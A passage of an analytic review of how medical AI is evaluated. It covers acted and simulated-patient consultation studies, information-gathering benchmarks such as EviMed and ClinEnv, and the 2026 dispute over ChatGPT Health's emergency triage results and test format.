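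Text chat may have put the physicians at a disadvantage, since few of them normally see patients that way. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this from a pilot with 20 cases. A language model scored each consultation against a checklist for the case.

| | AMIE | Physicians | AMIE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
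| Text | 72.4% | 55.6% | 16.8 points |
| Audio | 73.7% | 66.7% | 7.0 points |
| Video | 79.7% | 68.9% | 10.8 points |

The difference was largest in history-taking. Physicians scored 57.5% in text and 77.5% by voice, while AMIE scored 78.3% in both. These figures are imprecise because there were only 20 cases, but they suggest that the early studies made physicians look worse at questioning patients than they are.

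### The August 2026 video study

The main study compared AMIE by video, AMIE by text, and physicians by video on 100 new cases. Fifteen professional actors played the patients, and ten primary care physicians conducted the physician consultations. Twenty other primary care physicians then evaluated the recordings and the written diagnoses and plans. The same evaluator scored all three consultations for a case, in random order.

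#### Fast talk, slow reasoning

A patient on a video call expects an answer within a few seconds, which is too little time for careful diagnostic reasoning. AMIE therefore divides the work among three components that run at the same time:

- The Talker speaks with the patient. It uses little computation and looks at only the last five seconds of video.
- The Planner updates the diagnosis and a list of goals, such as finding out when the pain began. It runs at most once every ten seconds.
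- The Perception Agent examines a longer stretch of sound and video and keeps a record of what it finds, so a cough at the start of the call can still inform the diagnosis at the end.

Before each reply, the Talker reads the latest notes from the other two components without waiting for them to finish. An earlier system that waited for its planner took an average of 21.4 seconds to reply, compared with 2.6 seconds for the new one. In development tests with software playing the patient, adding the two slow components raised the consultation score from 71% for the Talker alone to 87%.

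#### Where AMIE did better

Each case had its own 20-point checklist. In a case of gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining), six points were for history-taking, including one for reviewing the patient's medicines, especially her painkillers. The rest were for observation and examination, reasoning, treatment and communication. Evaluators could give half a point for an item the examinee partly met.

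| | AMIE, video | AMIE, text | Physicians, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis in first place | 91% | 90% | 77% |
| Right diagnosis in the top three | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| Checklist: history-taking | 86% | 85% | 78% |
| Checklist: perception and examination | 74% | 41% | 47% |
| Checklist: reasoning and diagnosis | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| Checklist: treatment plan | 79% | 78% | 67% |
| Checklist: communication | 85% | 80% | 68% |
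| Checklist: overall | 83% | 75% | 68% |

AMIE's lead over the physicians who consulted by video was statistically significant on every row except the top three diagnoses. Consultations in both video arms averaged about nine minutes, so longer conversations don't explain the lead.

The largest gap was in perception and examination. AMIE guided patients through physical tests step by step, whereas the physicians often relied on questions. Even AMIE's text version, which couldn't see the patient, scored 51% on a separate rating of how well it worked with the patient on an examination, compared with 39% for the physicians. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have followed habits from in-person care, where they can examine the patient themselves.

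The extra examining earned AMIE many points, but the video version's diagnoses were right only about as often as the text version's. A checklist gives credit for a test even if the result couldn't change the decision, so a physician loses points for skipping a test of little value. The cases may also have been too easy to reveal the benefit of seeing the patient. They weren't designed to be unsolvable by text, and AMIE could often make up for an unseen sign by asking about it. Video might matter more if, for example, a patient named one medicine while holding up the bottle of another.

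AMIE also made mistakes a careful observer would have caught. It didn't notice when one patient demonstrated movements of the left knee instead of the right. In some cases it didn't tell patients which warning signs should make them seek help.

#### Where physicians were preferred

Nagda and colleagues report that the actors preferred physicians for building rapport and partnership. The physicians scored 82% to AMIE's 81% for rapport, 74% to 66% for partnership, and 77% to 67% for showing interest in the patient as a person, but chance could explain all three differences. The actors rated AMIE higher for assessing their condition (91% to 81%) and explaining it (88% to 79%), and both differences narrowly reached statistical significance.

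The seven actors who were interviewed described AMIE as thorough, unhurried and more consistent in its empathy than the physicians. But they missed jokes, small talk and a natural rhythm of conversation, and some took AMIE's silences for a lost connection. They wanted a human for serious or life-threatening problems.

#### How far the comparison reaches

The study had many cases but only ten physicians, who had one to nine years of experience after their training and each handled about ten cases. The statistical tests treat the cases as the sample, so they are good evidence that AMIE outscored these ten physicians, but weaker evidence about physicians in general.

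AMIE also worked on its diagnoses and treatment plans after each call, writing several drafts and combining them. This gave it time for reasoning that it couldn't do while talking. That is reasonable for a system that reports to a doctor afterwards, but a patient who needs an answer during the call wouldn't get the same quality.

### Psychiatrists as patients

A psychiatric patient may hide heavy drinking or suicidal thoughts from someone who asks too bluntly or too soon. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this by having 32 psychiatrists play patients. Their instructions listed facts to share freely and facts to reveal only if the model asked directly or had earned the patient's trust. At each turn of the chat, the psychiatrists decided whether the model had done enough to learn a guarded fact.

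Suppose a patient complains of poor sleep and hides that he drinks every night. The psychiatrist playing him might deny it if the model's second message is "Do you abuse alcohol?", but might mention the drinking if the model first asks about his evenings, acknowledges how tired he must be, and then asks what he does to get to sleep. The study used psychiatrists instead of ordinary actors because a fixed script can't easily anticipate every conversation.

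The study compared two versions of a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and gave both identical instructions. One version had additional training in conversations with patients played by software. The same psychiatrist played each of the 60 cases to both versions, at least 48 hours apart and without knowing which was which. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the 120 transcripts.

| | Original model | Trained model |
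|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills, from 1 to 5 | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Appropriate differential diagnosis | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Consultations with invented clinical details | 5 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Median number of messages from the model | 8 | 60 |

The trained model received the higher overall score in 46 of the 60 pairs. Some of its advantage may come from continuing the conversation for longer, because a model that stops after eight messages has little chance to earn a patient's trust. Across the cases, the gain in score was not clearly correlated with the number of extra messages (a correlation of 0.18, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.43), but this doesn't rule out a moderate correlation. The chats had no turn limit, and a real patient in distress might not stay for 60 messages.

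Even the trained model failed to provide comprehensive and appropriate treatment in over half of the consultations. No human clinicians played the doctor, so the study can't show how the model compares with a psychiatrist. Schmidgall and colleagues also warn that software screening a model's replies for harmful content can't detect when the model leaves out a question. They propose that the software instead keep the interview open until the model has asked a list of mandatory safety questions.

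Letting the psychiatrists judge each question makes the conversation more lifelike but the test less standardized. A stricter psychiatrist may withhold a fact that a more lenient one would reveal. Using the same psychiatrist for both versions of the model removes much of this problem when comparing them, but each version's score still depends on the psychiatrist. The result for any one pair of transcripts also depends partly on how strict the graders were, because only one psychiatrist graded each transcript, and a different one graded the other transcript in the pair.

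### What acted cases leave out

An actor can wince while pressing on the stomach but can't produce a rash or yellow eyes. Nagda and colleagues limited their consultations to signs that actors could portray. To cover a wider range, they also used 500 short test scenarios, 283 of them based on online videos of real patients. In these scenarios, AMIE scored 3% on nystagmus (involuntary eye movements), 24% on tremor and 29% on recognising emotional states. A language model did the grading, so the exact figures are uncertain. But AMIE's 74% for perception and examination in the acted consultations clearly doesn't extend to these signs.

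The video study also had no children, pregnant patients or hospital inpatients, and excluded skin conditions, intimate examinations and routine follow-up of chronic illness. The actors were aged 20 to 75, with a median age between 30 and 40. Frail patients with several illnesses, poor hearing or memory problems are harder to question and may also struggle with a video call.

The physicians had to keep their cameras off because AMIE had no face and the researchers wanted the arms to look alike. This made the comparison more even but took away eye contact and facial expressions, which help physicians gain a patient's trust. The rapport ratings therefore probably understate how well physicians can connect with patients on an ordinary video call. The actors could still tell AMIE apart by its synthetic voice.

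Real patients may behave differently when they know they are talking to a machine. Nagda and colleagues cite a study by Reis and colleagues in which people described their symptoms less well when they believed they were talking to a chatbot instead of a physician. An actor whose script lists the symptoms will give much the same description to both, so an OSCE can miss this effect.

Actors can be too helpful in other ways. In the gastritis case, the patient has taken ibuprofen almost every day for two weeks, which probably caused her stomach pain. The actor is supposed to reveal this only when asked about medicines, but the script has her add, "Could that be making it worse?", which points the examinee to the diagnosis. The script also lists questions the patient wants answered, including whether she can safely keep taking ibuprofen. If the actor raises this before the examinee asks about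 medicines, the examinee learns about the ibuprofen without asking. A real patient might not mention the ibuprofen even when asked, because she doesn't think of a painkiller from the supermarket as a medicine.

Psychiatrists who play patients may have a similar bias. They know which symptoms belong to each disorder and, as Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge, may present them too neatly, as a textbook would.

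Finally, every case has an answer that its writers chose in advance. This makes scoring possible, but it can hide uncertainty that a good doctor should recognise. The gastritis checklist gives two points for appropriately ruling out urgent conditions, including an ulcer, even though the same answer key lists an ulcer as a plausible alternative diagnosis. A doctor on a video call can judge an ulcer unlikely but can't exclude it. The sensible course is to stop the ibuprofen, start treatment and see the patient again in two to four weeks. The checklist gives one point for planning that follow-up.

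In each of its five medical fields, the video study included two cases where the complaint had already gone away. These cases can show whether a doctor diagnoses illness in healthy people, but they still have a known answer. In ordinary practice, some patients leave without a diagnosis. Google has also tried AMIE with real clinic patients, for whom nobody had written an answer key. An acted examination could come closer to ordinary practice by including cases where no question reveals the decisive fact, and by giving full marks to an examinee who explains what remains unknown and arranges a safe way to find out.

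## What do software-simulated patients show about information gathering?

Each acted consultation takes up an actor's time, which limits how many cases a study can include. Researchers have therefore tried replacing the actor with a language model. This lets them run thousands of consultations and record every fact the tested model uncovers, although the software may not behave as a real patient would. Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024) turned medical exam questions into simulated consultations in *AgentClinic* and found that accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of its original level.

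### How a simulated consultation works

Suppose a faulty boiler is poisoning a woman with carbon monoxide. Testers break her case file into ten facts and divide them between two programs.

| Held by | Facts |
|---|---|
| Simulated patient | Headaches for three weeks; nausea in the mornings; headaches fade at work; husband has headaches too; no history of migraine; doesn't smoke |
| Test module | Normal blood pressure; normal neurological examination; 98% on a finger oxygen sensor; 14% on a carboxyhaemoglobin test |

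The tested model starts with only the opening complaint, three weeks of headaches. It asks the woman to tell it everything about her health, but the patient software reveals nothing because its rules reject such broad requests. The model then asks when the headaches come and go, and the software replies that they fade at work. When the model asks whether anyone else at home has them, the reply mentions the husband. The model orders a brain scan, but the test module reports that no result is available because the case file doesn't contain one. Finally, the model orders the carboxyhaemoglobin test, which measures how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying carbon monoxide. The result is far above normal, and the model correctly diagnoses carbon monoxide poisoning.

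A grader, usually another language model, compares the transcript with the case file or a checklist. The tested model has uncovered four of the ten facts, counting the opening complaint. On a checklist, it might still lose points for not telling the couple to stay out of the house.

Benchmarks differ in how many findings they release per request. The report software in *DiagTrace* (2026) releases at most one, while other benchmarks release several. A model may therefore need more questions to learn the same facts on one benchmark than on another, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

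### MedSP1000

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents MedSP1000, a benchmark of 1,638 cases and 24,602 checklist items built from peer-reviewed teaching material that medical educators wrote for actors and simulations. An AI agent divided each case into an opening description for the tested model, a script for the patient, test results and events for a controller, and a checklist for the grader. The controller can also move the case to a new stage, such as a sudden deterioration, once the tested model declares the current one finished.

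GPT-5.5 did best of the seven models, completing 60.4% of all items. Baichuan-M3 was the better of the two models with specialised medical training, but it did worse than all five general models.

| Area | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Baichuan-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient care | 67.7% | 62.9% | 47.9% |
| Professionalism | 66.6% | 62.5% | 46.4% |
| Working within the health system | 56.7% | 48.6% | 27.1% |
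| Communication | 56.2% | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| Medical knowledge | 53.4% | 53.7% | 33.6% |
| Learning from practice | 25.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| All items | 60.4% | 57.4% | 40.0% |

Items in the weakest area typically require a doctor to admit an error or recognise the limits of their own knowledge without being prompted. Other misses were more specific. In a stroke case, GPT-5.5 correctly decided to give a clot-dissolving drug, but it started a blood-pressure drug at 20 mg instead of 10 mg and didn't document the patient's consent to the risks. In a case about nutrition in pregnancy, it took a detailed history of the woman's diet but never told her the recommended fish intake or answered her last two questions.

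More computation barely helped. On 100 cases that clinicians had checked, GPT-5.5 scored 67.1% alone and 68.0% as a team of five simulated specialists. In one case, the team voted 3–2 to end the treatment of a two-year-old in intensive care before anyone had measured the child's blood sugar or given fluids.

The study reports no scores for doctors or students on the same cases, so a score of 60% isn't necessarily a fail. The score also measures more than information gathering. In the pregnancy case, the model had gathered enough facts to give useful advice but didn't give it.

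### Does good diagnosis ensure good questioning?

Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, measured questioning separately from diagnosis. Their benchmark, EviMed, has 1,000 cases from five sources, including examination questions, hospital records and reports of rare diseases. The simulated patient reveals at most two facts per reply, and the tested model has up to 16 turns. If $E$ is the set of relevant facts in a case and $\hat E$ the set the model uncovers, the information coverage rate is

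$$\text{ICR}=\frac{|\hat E\cap E|}{|E|}$$

The model in the headache case would score 4/10, or 40%. Long and colleagues describe the facts in $E$ as necessary for the diagnosis. But GPT-5-mini produced them by splitting up the whole case description, and the published method has no step for selecting the decisive ones.

Each model diagnosed every case twice, once from the complete file and once by asking. The table shows averages over the five sources.

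| Model | Right diagnosis, complete file | Right diagnosis, interactive | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.0% | 56.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.9% | 40.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.8% | 46.5% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.1% | 32.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9% | 26.5% | 53.0% |
| Meditron3-8B | 37.9% | 12.9% | 29.7% |
| Average of all ten models | 52.8% | 33.0% | 46.4% |

The average drop is about 20 percentage points, or 38% of the score with the complete file. GPT-5-mini diagnosed better than DeepSeek-V3.2 from complete files but worse when it had to ask for information. Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with further medical training, diagnosed slightly better than the original model from complete files, but its interactive accuracy was half as high and its coverage was much lower. The extra training may have damaged its overall ability to hold a conversation,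 not just its choice of questions.

Long and colleagues also split the work between two models. One asked the questions, while the other made the diagnosis, checked whether the evidence supported it, and told the first what was missing.

| | Qwen2.5-7B diagnoses | GPT-5-mini diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B asks | 26.6% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5-mini asks | 27.1% | 51.5% |

When GPT-5-mini made the diagnosis, the much weaker Qwen model was the better questioner by almost 7 points. This is good evidence that a model can be better than another at questioning patients but worse at diagnosing them. The choice of diagnosing model made a larger difference, 24 to 32 points, though part of that may come from better feedback to the questioner.

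*Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, May 2026) made a similar comparison across 468 cases and 15 models, using a simulator inspired by the OSCE. The model first learns only the patient's basic details and main complaint, and must ask specifically about the history, examination or tests to learn more. Average accuracy fell from 48.1% with the complete file to 35.3% when models had to ask for information, a smaller drop than on EviMed. The disclosure rules and the mix of cases may explain the difference, as EviMed includes rare diseases, which caused some of its largest losses.

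In a comparison of four of the models, DeepSeek's distilled models did better than ordinary Qwen models of the same size when they had the complete file, but worse when they had to ask for information. The distilled models had learned from the written reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Complete file | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 49.4% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.4% | 33.9% |
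| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 42.5% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 47.0% | 23.3% |

Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Qwen3-32B, another reasoning model, had the second-highest interactive accuracy, at 48.3%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the distilled models learned to reason over facts they already had, which gave them little practice deciding what to ask next.

Models often settled on a diagnosis too early. Many diagnoses that were correct with the complete file became entirely wrong, not just less precise, in the interactive version. The share of cases in which a model gathered and cited all the key evidence fell by 24.4 percentage points, almost twice the drop in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct in 49.4% of interactive cases but had full evidence in only 42.5%. Zhan and colleagues conclude that about 7% of its cases had a correct diagnosis without full evidence.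 That figure is a minimum, because the model may have had full evidence in some cases that it got wrong.

Both comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier. Their complete files may also be unrealistically helpful. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) found that diagnosis was markedly easier from case descriptions than from the structured information available when the patient arrived.

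### Concerns that patients withhold

Even a model that asks about the right subject may not get an answer if the patient is afraid or embarrassed. *MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 cases based on online discussions between patients and clinicians. Each simulated patient hides concerns such as a fear of treatment, a false belief about a drug, or worries about cost.

The simulated patient reveals a concern only after enough good questioning. Software rates each message from the clinician on features such as empathy and open questions, and combines these ratings with how closely the wording matches the concern. This gives a probability $p_t$ that the message would draw out the concern. A running score then combines it with the effect of earlier messages:

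$$E_{t+1}=\alpha E_t+(1-\alpha)p_t$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the earlier messages. The patient reveals the concern once $E$ passes a high threshold or stays above a lower one for several turns. In a second task, the clinician must also address the main concern and guide the patient towards a suitable plan. The study compared five models with 159 human clinicians, whose conversations averaged about eight turns.

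| | Concerns revealed | Main concern addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Human clinicians | 56% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8 turns | 52% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2, 8 turns | 25% | 8% |
| Doctor-R1, 8 turns | 35% | 15% |
| Doctor-R1, up to 20 turns | 76% | 43% |

GPT-5.2 drew out fewer than half as many concerns as the clinicians, although a separate evaluation rated it more empathetic. In its written findings, it named the specific concerns almost as accurately as the clinicians, but many of these were correct guesses that the patient had never confirmed. A doctor would still need to confirm such a guess, for example that a patient is worried about money, before changing the treatment.

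With up to 20 turns, Doctor-R1, a model trained for medical questioning, matched the clinicians' success rate in the second task, but often on different cases. Both succeeded in 63 cases, and each succeeded alone in 65. When only the clinician succeeded, Doctor-R1 spent 89% of its turns on reassurance or instructions and less than 1% asking about concerns. One patient with a knee injury lived on a remote island. The clinician asked about cost and travel and suggested a remote consultation. Doctor-R1 recommended an orthopaedic specialist from the outset and never learned about the travel problem.

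These results depend on the formula for $E$, which may reward different questions from those that would persuade a real patient. The clinicians were also typing to software, and 65% had only one to five years' experience.

### Decisions that the model can't take back

Hospital doctors have to treat patients before they know everything, and they can't undo a dose they have already given. *ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns 3,509 real hospital admissions into sequences of decisions. At each stage, the model can question a simulated patient and nurse, request laboratory results and read earlier records. It must commit to its decisions before it sees the next stage.

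GPT-5.4 matched the real team's decisions best of the seven models, with an average score of 0.31 out of 1. It scored 0.51 on stages that asked only for diagnoses and 0.17 on those that asked for treatment. Models usually proposed a plausible type of drug but seldom the one the team had chosen. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these answers may have been reasonable alternatives.

Later stages were much harder. GPT-5.4's score on treatment decisions fell from 0.21 at the first treatment stage to below 0.03 by the fourth. It went from making about four queries per stage to over fifty, but still uncovered only about 45% of the facts. Across all stages, the share of facts uncovered was almost uncorrelated with decision quality (a correlation of 0.08).

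Lu and colleagues conclude that models lack clinical judgment rather than access to information. The correlation only weakly supports this, because coverage counts every fact equally. GPT-5.4 uncovered 89% of the nurse's facts but only 25% of the laboratory's, so it may often have lacked the one result that should have determined the choice of drug.

The decisions are irreversible only in that the model can't withdraw them. The next stage comes from the real patient's record, so a dangerous drug choice doesn't make the simulated patient worse. The software also specifies how many drugs, procedures and diagnoses to submit, so the benchmark can't test whether the model waits when it should.

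### Early and late in a case

A doctor who doesn't know which diseases to consider will struggle to choose good questions. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao et al., *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) tested whether models could identify the diseases to consider, without requiring them to ask questions. The study gave 21 models 29 written cases in stages and scored the answers at each one. According to HealthDay (2026), every model failed more than 80% of the time on the differential diagnosis, which is the list of possible diseases, but less than 40% of the time on the final diagnosis.

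The scoring probably exaggerates this gap. According to the medical website Peter Attia MD, an answer counted as a failure unless it was completely right. That standard is harder to meet with a list than with a single diagnosis. If a list needed five conditions and a model had an independent 72% chance of getting each one right, it would fail 81% of the time.

A model's low scores early in a case also don't mean that doctors would do better. The medical reference service epocrates describes a study by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science* that compared a model with attending physicians on 76 emergency cases. At the first assessment, when information was scarcest, the model identified the correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0–55.3% for the physicians.

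### Would an expert ask fewer questions?

Suppose a second model questions the woman with headaches. It asks about nausea, migraine and smoking, checks her blood pressure and nerves, and takes a finger-sensor reading, which can look normal in carbon monoxide poisoning. It then diagnoses tension headaches. This model scores 70% for coverage because it uncovered seven of the ten facts, while the model that found the poisoning scored 40%.

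*ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B had the highest score of 15 models for complete history-taking, though only 3.8 out of 10, and the lowest diagnostic accuracy. The benchmark generates new cases from a database of diseases and symptoms and also measures efficiency. Its hit rate is the share of a model's findings that are positive, meaning the patient has the symptom or the test is abnormal.

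| Model | Right diagnosis | Turns | Positive findings | Negative findings | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.9% | 6.6 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 71.7% | 8.3 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.6% | 6.5 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.4% | 3.9 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 5.7 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 58% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as accurate as GPT-4.1-mini with far fewer findings, so GPT-4.1-mini's extra questions seem to have added little. DeepSeek-R1 asked the fewest questions and was less accurate than both, which suggests that it often stopped too soon. The hit rate is a poor measure of question quality because it penalises negative answers. In the emergency-department example, a negative blood test allowed the doctor to send a patient home.

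Other benchmarks directly penalise excess queries or content. *Medchain* (2024) subtracts points for irrelevant content. ClinEnv lowers its efficiency score when a model averages more than one query per source. With four sources, eight queries that uncover 60% of the facts score 0.30, while four that uncover 40% score 0.40. ClinEnv's score discourages needless questions, but it also penalises useful follow-ups and still treats all facts as equally important.

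Checklists can therefore reward thoroughness over judgment, and this may be true of MedSP1000. Its longer consultations tended to score higher, which Liang and colleagues attribute partly to checklist credit for uncovering more information. But some thoroughness is worth rewarding, since asking about the husband's headaches helps with the diagnosis and may also save his life.

Asking selectively, as experts do, explains at most part of strong models' low coverage. GPT-5 lost 24 points on EviMed when it had to ask for the facts, so it must have missed some that mattered. When a second copy of GPT-5-mini checked the evidence and asked for what was missing, coverage rose from 39.8% to 56.4% and accuracy from 40.7% to 51.5%.

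A fairer score would give most weight to facts that could change the decision, as Tang and colleagues' regret measure does for planning tasks. It would also accept different sets of facts that justify the same diagnosis. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure has trouble with this. Experienced doctors could help set the standard by working through the same simulated cases. EviMed, ClinDEF, ClinEnv and MedSP1000 report no results from doctors doing this, so it's unclear whether an expert would uncover 40% of the facts or 80%.

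## Can the test itself create or hide a failure?

How well a model questions a simulated patient depends partly on the rules programmed into that patient. Simpler tests also have rules that can change the result. In 2026, researchers disagreed about how often ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, fails to direct people with emergencies to hospital. Much of the dispute was about how the testers had made it answer.

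### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it through the ordinary website. *Nature Medicine* published their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in February.

The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. The team ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether something made it hard to get care, and whether relatives or friends had played down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses, each of which had to include one of four letters:

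- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the right answers. Half the vignettes had a single right answer, and the rest were edge cases with two acceptable answers, such as C or D.

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence. The last instruction began, "If you would normally ask clarifying questions, still choose the best TRIAGE option".

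The best-known result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than they required. That figure comes from 33 of 64 responses and covers only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four conditions with more obvious symptoms.

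| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Asthma, with test results | 16 | 13 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 16 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

Across all six conditions, the rate is 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is a general rate for emergencies, because each depends on which conditions the team included. The 64 responses are also far from independent. A reviewer pointed out in the study's *Peer Review File* that the 16 conditions mostly didn't change the triage level, so the team had tested a few cases many times. The authors agreed.

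The asthma failures are still worrying. In the version with test results, a 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and their blood oxygen was low. ChatGPT Health usually answered C, reasoning that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises emergencies with classic symptoms but misses those where the danger comes from how the illness is developing.

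#### Relatives who play down the symptoms

In edge cases, ChatGPT Health departed from its usual answer in 13.3% of responses when relatives or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when they hadn't. After adjustment for differences between cases, the odds of a different answer were 11.7 times as high when they had.

This was less dangerous than it sounds. Only 21 of the 40 changed answers across the two groups moved towards less urgent care. Most changes were between acceptable answers, and only 3 of the 480 edge-case responses were less urgent than the acceptable range. In clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common when relatives had played down the symptoms (13.4% versus 17.9%), a difference that chance could explain.

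### The reply and its reversal

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) objects that the prompt resembles an exam more than a conversation with a patient. An earlier version, by Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, attributed the failure to the format and "not model capability". The new title is more cautious because a second experiment partly contradicted the first.

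The first experiment gave five models 17 scenarios, once with the exam-style rules and once as patient-style messages with no rules about how to answer. Average accuracy was 6.4 points higher with the patient-style messages, at 70.1%. The team then changed only the answer format of an asthma case. When required to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 always recommended it in both formats.

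Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite a separate analysis of small open models that offers a possible explanation. Internal signals linked to medical concepts were active while the models read the case, whichever form of answer was required, but inactive when they chose a letter.

The first experiment replaced the original vignettes with scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction, and some of these were easier. The new ketoacidosis patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing rapidly, whereas the original patient was alert and could keep down sips of fluid.

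In the second experiment, the researchers gave six models the original 60 vignettes, using only the reference versions, which had no reassuring relative or obstacle to care. They also had a language model rewrite the vignettes in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts.

| Message | Form of answer | Accuracy, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
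| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's voice | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Removing the answer rules from the original wording barely changed accuracy (80.6%, compared with 81.4% in the matching runs). With the rewritten messages, models did better when they had to choose a letter, the opposite of what the asthma experiment had suggested.

In every free-text answer scored as under-triage, the model recommended same-day care. The scale has no level for same-day care, since D means now and C means within 24–48 hours. The judges chose C. By a rough keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers also made more urgent care depend on something the patient was asked to check or report. For the asthma patient, such an answer might be "See a doctor today, but go to the emergency department if the inhaler stops helping." This advice could be sensible or could cause a dangerous delay,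 depending on how soon the patient can see the doctor and whether they notice getting worse.

A forced choice can therefore hide a failure as well as create one. If a model picks D when it has to choose a letter but tells real users to see a doctor later today, the letter makes its advice look more urgent than it is. The experiment can't show how often this happens. The models produced a new response for each format, so their advice may have changed between formats, or only its score may have.

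### What each design can establish

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the actual product, so their study is good evidence that ChatGPT Health, as it was in January 2026, usually gave the wrong letter for one asthma case. It can't show how often the product misses emergencies in ordinary conversations. The team tried only one prompt template, with and without space for test results. A reviewer suggested letting the model answer freely and sorting the answers into levels afterwards, but the team kept the forced choice and listed it as a limitation.

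Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that the format affects the measured result, but not that it caused ChatGPT Health's failures. They reached their models through the developer interface and didn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. The study log lists a version of GPT-5 mini as the model behind ChatGPT Health, and they didn't test that version. ChatGPT Health may have been worse at these cases than the models they tested.

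Their use of only the reference vignettes may also hide failures. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four reference emergencies, which seems much better than its 33 of 64 across all versions. But the symptoms-only asthma case was the only one of that vignette's 16 versions it got right. A separate check with the original prompts found a similar problem in Claude Opus 4.6, which sent the symptoms-only ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department in all eight versions without a reassuring relative, but in only one of the eight with one. The relatives' effect could therefore be more dangerous in some models than in ChatGPT Health.

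OpenAI objected to the original study on similar grounds. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also pointed out that follow-up questions can change the assessment of risk. This is a good reason not to treat 52% as a real-world rate, but it isn't evidence that the real rate is lower. For that, OpenAI would have to show that the product asks the right questions and then gives the right advice.

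Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that performance with real patients is unlikely to be better than in their test, because their vignettes were complete and clear while real patients leave things out. A trial with members of the public gives this some support. Ranji notes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that accuracy in that trial dropped dramatically when real people supplied the information, partly because they left details out.

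The team's own findings make the argument less certain for emergencies. Without test results, overall accuracy fell from 77.9% to 54.6%, but under-triage of emergencies was 47%, compared with 56% when the test results were included. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that less information makes a missed emergency more likely. Normal-looking test results may even lead a model to underestimate how urgent a case is.

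The direct way to settle the dispute is to let the model ask questions before scoring its advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend doing this with scripted answers, but all their own conditions used a single message. Neither study therefore tested the model's ability to ask questions, which is central to OpenAI's objection.

### How realistic are simulated users?

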